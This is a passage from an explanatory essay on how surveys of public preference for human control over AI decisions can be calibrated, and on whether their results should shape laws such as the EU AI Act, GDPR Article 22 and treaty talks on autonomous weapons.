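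Giving people more time can also help. Cook and colleagues gave half of their respondents a night to think about a choice of vaccines, and this group made fewer inconsistent choices and said they would pay less. In later work the reduction was as large as 40%. A night's delay would suit questions about a cancer diagnosis, since real patients often have time to talk to their families. But in a study of payments for better hygiene in Africa, people who had time to think gave answers further from what they later did.

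Consequential scripts tell respondents who will use the results and how. They make people more likely to believe that their answers matter, but their effect on the answers varies. In surveys about renewable energy, Zawojska and colleagues found that willingness to pay was higher among people who believed more strongly that the survey would affect policy, and lower among those who believed more strongly that they would really have to pay. A script that mentions only the policy could therefore inflate the measured demand for human control. The script should also explain, just as clearly, who would pay for the extra judges or doctors.

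Where a real choice exists, the most convincing remedy is to calibrate the survey against it. In the earlier invented survey, the weights were 0.90 for a doctor's decision and −0.015 for each dollar, which make the doctor worth $60. Suppose a clinic then offers patients a free AI reading or an equally fast and accurate doctor's reading for $40. The survey weights put the difference between the doctor's reading and the AI's at 0.90 − 40 × 0.015 = 0.30, which predicts that 57% of patients will choose the doctor. Only 43% do, which implies a difference of −0.30.

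The clinic's figure has two possible explanations. Patients may care less about having a doctor than they said, in which case the doctor's true weight is 0.30 and the decision is worth $20. Or they may care more about money, in which case each dollar has a weight of −0.03 and the decision is worth $30. The clinic can find out which is right by also offering the doctor for free to some patients. Under the first explanation, 57% of them should choose the doctor, compared with 71% under the second.

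Buckell and Hess used real choices to correct a survey about smoking in a similar way, and the forecasts changed substantially. The method can't correct answers about trade-offs the clinic never offers, such as accepting more missed cancers to have a doctor.

### Decisions about life and liberty

No ethical experiment could let people choose real wrongful convictions or civilian deaths, so researchers can't directly calibrate survey answers about them. They also can't reuse a correction based on how patients in the clinic exaggerate about fees. A respondent who is careless with imaginary money may be very careful about an innocent person in prison, or she may be even less careful because she doesn't expect to be the defendant.

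The results on trade-offs are the most useful to apply here. The researcher should trust choices between two courts or two weapons more than the share of people who say they would support a given arrangement. But these are also moral choices, where even trade-offs can be biased, so the researcher should test how large the error could be.

Researchers can also check how wrong the survey would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented trial example, people would accept up to 20 extra wrongful convictions per 1,000 defendants to have a judge instead of the AI. Dividing 20 by the lowest and highest ratios in the table gives about 15 and 6. If judges wrongly convict five more people per 1,000 defendants than the AI does, the average respondent still prefers a judge with either ratio. If they wrongly convict ten more, the answer depends on the ratio, and a legislator shouldn't treat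 the survey as settling the matter. These ratios come from studies of money payments, so they only suggest how large an error to consider. A survey about a public rule could also understate how many extra wrongful convictions people would accept.

Votes are the only real choices that cover such decisions. If a state holds a referendum on AI judges, researchers could survey its voters a few weeks earlier, using the same wording and tax as the referendum. They could tell random groups of respondents different error rates for the AI and see which group's answers came closest to the result. That would help show what voters had assumed about the AI, which can't be learned from the vote alone.

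## Deciding whether the results should bind rules on human control

Even a survey that perfectly predicted a referendum on AI judges would not settle whether legislators should do what the public wants. Some laws already require human control over certain decisions, and diplomats are discussing rules for weapons. These rules address different objections to AI, so evidence about what people object to may support one rule but not another.

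### The rules at the end of 2026

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with making it central to that debate. From 2013 the group published papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Governments and the public could understand the idea without technical knowledge, and it was vague enough for states with different positions to support it. It also let diplomats discuss how much control humans should have over any weapon instead of arguing about which weapons count as autonomous.

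The vagueness later became a problem, because states agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force but not on what control this requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that humans should act as a fail-safe when a weapon goes wrong, be accountable for what it does, and exercise moral judgement over the use of force. Better software could make the human fail-safe unnecessary, but humans would still be needed to take responsibility and exercise moral judgement. Under their proposal, strict human control would be the default, and states could agree to relax it for a particular weapon if humans could still fill all three roles.

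No treaty requires this yet. In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention requires all 128 members to agree. Under the compromise described in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted that states did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument.

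For civilian uses, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a detailed rule for "high-risk" AI. This category includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's guide to the law. The current text, in the Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

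Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to make or approve each decision, so an AI could make decisions itself and still comply if a human can intervene. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

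The stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it mostly addresses objections about how well AI performs. Developers can adjust oversight to the level of risk, but no clause ends oversight once a system makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors. The article also does not guarantee that supervisors will catch the system's mistakes, since human reviewers often miss them.

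These oversight requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much and that the EU only delayed those demands without changing them.

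Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions if a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rule simply by having an employee follow the score.

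Article 22 of the GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its draft would let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their own position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

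### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

None of these rules gives public opinion direct legal force, but the Martens Clause in the laws of war might. Delegates to a peace conference in The Hague adopted it in 1899, and later treaties repeat it. Where existing law has no specific rule, the clause protects people by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Millar and Moon argue in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that the clause gives the public a say in what is permissible in war, especially with new technologies.

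Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued in 2018 that growing opposition to them shows that the public conscience supports a ban. It relied on polls and the views of governments, scientists and religious leaders. More recent evidence is consistent with this argument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 94% of British respondents supported international controls on AI weapons in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty. That October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for negotiations on an instrument, five voted against and nine abstained.

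Critics reply that the clause refers to conscience, which is a considered judgement about right and wrong, while a poll also picks up fear, self-interest and first impressions. In *The Martens Clause* (2000), the legal scholar Antonio Cassese traced the clause to a diplomatic compromise and argued that it didn't create a new source of law. The clause also applies only where existing law leaves a gap, and Russia contends that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, as JURIST notes.

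Human Rights Watch can answer part of this, because it didn't rely only on polls. But a respondent can support a treaty to control AI weapons without wanting a ban, and the 94% who said yes didn't have to give anything up. The vote of 163 countries is better evidence of what states accept, although they voted for negotiations without settling what the rules would prohibit.

Millar and Moon also warn that many polls ask about particular missions, such as drone strikes on terrorists, and that this influences the answers. They recommend asking about the nature of autonomous weapons instead. This would avoid tying the result to one kind of enemy. But in the nine-country military survey, many people seem to have endorsed the principle of human control and still accepted an autonomous weapon.

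A better test would be to ask people whether they support the principle, tell them how many civilian lives would be lost by following it, and then ask whether they still support it. Their answers would be closer to a judgement of conscience than ordinary poll results are. States and courts would still have to decide what legal effect the answers have.

### The case for giving preferences binding force

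One argument for making the results binding is legitimacy. Judges, soldiers and benefits officials exercise power in the public's name. If most citizens wouldn't authorise a machine to sentence people, a government that uses one for sentencing lacks their consent, however accurate the machine is.

A critic could reply that citizens already consent by electing legislators, and that they can vote out legislators but not a survey sample. That is a good reason not to let survey results become law automatically. But elections are a poor guide to public opinion on individual questions, because a voter chooses a party for its whole programme and may never have considered who should decide on parole. A survey gives legislators information about such opinions that they wouldn't otherwise have.

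Compliance is a more practical reason for legislators to follow public preferences. The psychologist Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people are more willing to obey authorities whose procedures they consider fair. In medicine, people who distrust a service can stay away. Suppose an AI finds 5% more cancers than the specialist it replaces, but attendance falls by the 5.3% that the Australian breast screening experiment predicted for women who had been screened before. If the women who stay away are as likely to have cancer as the others, the programme will find slightly fewer cancers than before (1.05 × 0.947 = 0.994 times as many).

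However, this argument depends on what people do, and women may come to a screening they said they would avoid. A health service can try the AI in a few clinics and count how many women attend. If attendance doesn't fall, or recovers once women get used to the AI, the argument no longer supports a rule.

People subject to a decision also have a claim to say who may make it. A prisoner seeking parole has more at stake than a randomly surveyed taxpayer. He may feel that whoever decides whether he has changed should be able to understand what changing means, even if a machine predicts reoffending better.

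But the prisoner's possible future victims also have an interest in an accurate decision. The claim is more convincing when the choice mostly burdens the person making it, as when a patient waits longer for a doctor to read her scan.

### The case against

Opponents of making the results binding can argue that public opinion changes easily. In Switzerland, the share of people wanting only humans to decide rose by nearly half in 17 months. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) describes slower changes in attitudes toward transactions that some people want to make and others want to stop. Many people once objected to life insurance and to charging interest on loans, but both are now ordinary business. A law based on today's discomfort with AI could remain in force after the discomfort has faded.

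Public opinion can also be badly informed. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, cite evidence that the public misunderstands how armed forces use AI. In their own study, they explained each feature to Australians, who then designed a submarine and a drone on a fixed budget. Even participants who had said they opposed autonomous systems chose varying degrees of human control. The researchers conclude that a focus on human control can overlook other things people want, such as reliable systems that the military can retrieve.

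Unstable public opinion is a reason to repeat surveys and put an expiry date on the rules, but it doesn't justify ignoring the public. Researchers can inform respondents who misunderstand the issues, and legislators can amend laws when opinion changes. Voters in elections also misunderstand policies and change their minds, and few people think this makes elections worthless.

A harder problem is that majorities would decide for minorities. In one of Roth's examples, Californians voted in 1998 to ban the sale of horse meat for people to eat, and those who wanted to buy it lost the option. A ban on AI diagnosis would also take away an option from patients who want the faster or more accurate result. Some of them may want a machine because human officials have treated people like them badly.

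The majority's best defence is the distinction the philosopher Mark Sagoff draws in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) between what people want as consumers and what they judge right as citizens. He asked his students about a plan for a Disney ski resort in an undeveloped Californian valley. Many would have enjoyed the resort and few wanted to visit the valley as it was, but nearly all opposed building there. Similarly, a woman who would choose the AI for her own scan isn't contradicting herself if she votes to keep human readers so that the country doesn't lose their skills.

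Sagoff's distinction doesn't justify every restriction that citizens support. The woman's reason concerns a shared risk, and a patient who disagrees with her can argue about the evidence. A voter who would ban AI diagnosis only because it disgusts her gives other patients no comparable reason to accept worse care. So a survey should record both how many people want a rule for everyone and why they want it.

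The most serious objection is that people could die because a required human makes more mistakes than an AI would. If human readers miss three more cancers than an AI in every 10,000 women screened, requiring human readers would mean 300 more missed cancers per million women screened. The women with those cancers may never have wanted a human reader.

Societies do accept deaths to protect other values. In Roth's main example, almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, although patients die waiting for one and payment might persuade more people to donate. But Roth and other economists helped to organise kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with each other. Because no one is paid for a kidney, the exchanges save lives while avoiding what most people object to.

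Legislators can look for a way to meet the public's objection before they give up any accuracy. If people mainly object to a machine convicting a defendant without listening to him, a court could have a person hear the defendant and still use the AI's assessment of the evidence. If only a fully human decision will satisfy people, legislators should know how many extra errors it would cause. A survey can justify accepting those errors only if respondents were told about them.

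### From the type of preference to the type of rule

A survey result alone doesn't imply a rule. Legislators also need a moral reason to let one person's wish limit what others may do, and the strength of that reason depends on what people want.

If people want a human for themselves but don't mind what others choose, the law should give them a right to ask for one rather than make everyone use one. The GDPR already gives people a similar right to demand human intervention after certain automated decisions. The right needs limits where the choice would harm others, and legislators have to decide who pays, because a high fee would keep poorer people from using it.

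If people object because the AI makes too many mistakes, the law can require a human until independent tests show that the AI meets a stated accuracy standard. The requirement should then lapse, because people would no longer want it. Regulators should keep testing, because the errors could return when the system is updated or its users change.

**A reservation for humans** is a rule that only a human may make the decision, however good the AI becomes. It restricts people who would choose the AI and may lead to deaths, so it needs much stronger evidence. Respondents should still object to the AI making the decision when they see one that makes far fewer mistakes, after they have considered possible exceptions, and when researchers repeat the survey a year or two later. Most people should want the rule to apply to everyone, not just want a human for themselves. Finding that many people refuse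 the AI doesn't show this, since many of them might be satisfied with a right to ask for a human.

### A disability pension worked through

Suppose a government is considering using AI to decide claims for a disability pension. Each year 100,000 people who qualify apply, and officials wrongly refuse 80 in every 1,000. Researchers randomly divide adults into groups and tell each group a different error rate for the AI. They tell every group that officials and the AI approve equally few people who don't qualify. They then ask people whether they would want an official to decide their own claim, and whether an official should decide every claim. The results are invented.

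| Eligible people the AI wrongly refuses, per 1,000 | Want an official for their own claim | Want an official for every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80, the same as officials | 70% | 58% |
| 40 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 38% | 22% |

More than a third of people would still want an official to decide their own case when the AI makes one eighth as many mistakes, which supports a right to ask for one. If 38% of eligible applicants used that right, officials would wrongly refuse 3,040 of them a year and the AI would have wrongly refused 380, a difference of 2,660 people. Most of the harm would fall on the people who chose an official, and they would know the risk if the application form stated both error rates.

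A cheaper right would let the AI decide first and allow anyone it refused to ask an official to reconsider. Officials could then approve some of the people the AI had wrongly refused, though they might also approve some who don't qualify. The table doesn't show whether this would satisfy the 38%, because the survey offered only an official who decides the claim from the start. To find out, the researcher would need to add the option of asking an official to reconsider.

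The right-hand column mostly supports an accuracy standard. A majority wants officials to decide every claim when the AI is no more accurate than they are, but that majority disappears as the AI improves. If support falls at a steady rate between the first two rows, it reaches 50% when the AI wrongly refuses about 67 people per 1,000.

The legislature then has to choose whether an AI may wrongly refuse at most 80 people per 1,000 or at most 67. The officials wrongly refuse 80, so an AI that meets that standard answers any objection based only on performance. A standard of 67 follows the majority's view more closely, but it would bar an AI that wrongly refuses 70, and 1,000 more eligible people a year would be denied pensions than if that AI decided. The stricter standard makes sense temporarily if people doubt the published figures and independent auditors haven't yet checked them. After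 the audit, 80 is easier to defend. Either standard should also limit wrongful approvals, because otherwise a system could pass by approving everyone.

These results don't support a rule reserving these decisions for officials. When told that the AI wrongly refuses 10 people per 1,000, only 22% of respondents want officials to decide every claim, and some of them may not believe that error rate.

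Suppose instead that 70% still want officials in the bottom row. Most say the state owes a disabled person a decision by someone who can understand her life, and they still say so after considering exceptions and again two years later. Such evidence could support reserving these decisions for humans, even though officials would wrongly refuse 7,000 more people a year than the AI.

Before passing the law, the legislature should look separately at the answers of disabled people. If most of them preferred the AI, the reservation would harm them to uphold the majority's principle, and the legislature should reject it. If they agreed with the majority, a narrower rule might still be better. The AI could approve claims by itself, but an official would have to meet anyone it proposed to refuse and take responsibility for the decision. This would disappoint people who want every applicant to meet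 an official, but it would prevent most of the harm from officials' mistakes, because no official could refuse an eligible person whom the AI had approved.

### Options between binding and ignoring

A parliament could make the results advisory by requiring the government to commission a survey before it automates a public decision, publish the data and explain any departure from what people wanted. The ministry shouldn't write the questions, because it could leave out the error rates or offer only the choices it likes. An independent statistics office could run the survey and register its plan in advance.

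Defaults with an opt-out let people with different preferences use the same service, but the choice of default matters a lot. In the bottom row of the pension table, for example, 38% want an official and 62% would accept the AI. Suppose half of the people who get the option they don't want switch.

- If the AI is the default, 19% of applicants end up with an official.
- If an official is the default, 31% switch to the AI and 69% end up with an official.

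The public's preferences are the same in both cases, so the share of people who end up with each option mostly reflects the default the government chose. The government should normally set the default to the option that a majority of informed people want for themselves, which here is the AI, and make switching easy. But an opt-out can't protect anything that depends on many people taking part, such as the skills of human readers.

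Review dates allow for changes in opinion and technology. A law can expire unless the legislature renews it, or continue unless the legislature repeals it, and this determines who benefits if the legislature does nothing. A rule that requires a human only until AI meets an accuracy standard should expire automatically once the AI meets it, since the reason for the rule has gone. A rule that reserves a task for humans however accurate the AI is could continue until the legislature votes on it again, with a new survey required before the vote. If it expired by default, a protection that people still wanted might lapse because the legislature was too busy to vote on it.

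A citizens' assembly can show whether people keep their views after thinking about them. Randomly selected members of the public hear from experts and affected people over several weekends, then vote. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion and in 2017 recommended changing the law. Voters repealed the ban the following year. Members of an assembly on human control could hear from judges, former defendants and engineers, and answer the same choice questions at the beginning and end.

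An assembly of about 100 people is too small to measure national opinion precisely, and by the end its members know far more than the voters they represent. It is more useful for testing the reasons behind people's objections. If most members who objected at first change their minds after learning how the AI works, a legislature should be wary of turning that objection into a permanent rule. If the hearings lead more members to object, the original survey may have understated the problem.

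Constitutional limits prevent majorities from deciding some questions. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It doesn't specify that the tribunal must be human, since its drafters in 1950 had no reason to, so courts may eventually have to decide. They could use a survey to learn what people now expect of a fair trial, but a defendant shouldn't lose this right because most respondents would accept a cheaper procedure for him. A majority also shouldn't be able to insist on human judges because it expects them to treat a minority more harshly.

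A constitution could also adapt the default that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for weapons. For example, humans would decide whether to imprison someone unless two thirds of the legislature approved an exception for a particular use. This would protect defendants from a sudden swing in opinion towards AI. It would also let just over a third of legislators keep human judges even if most citizens and most defendants came to prefer a machine that convicted fewer innocent people.
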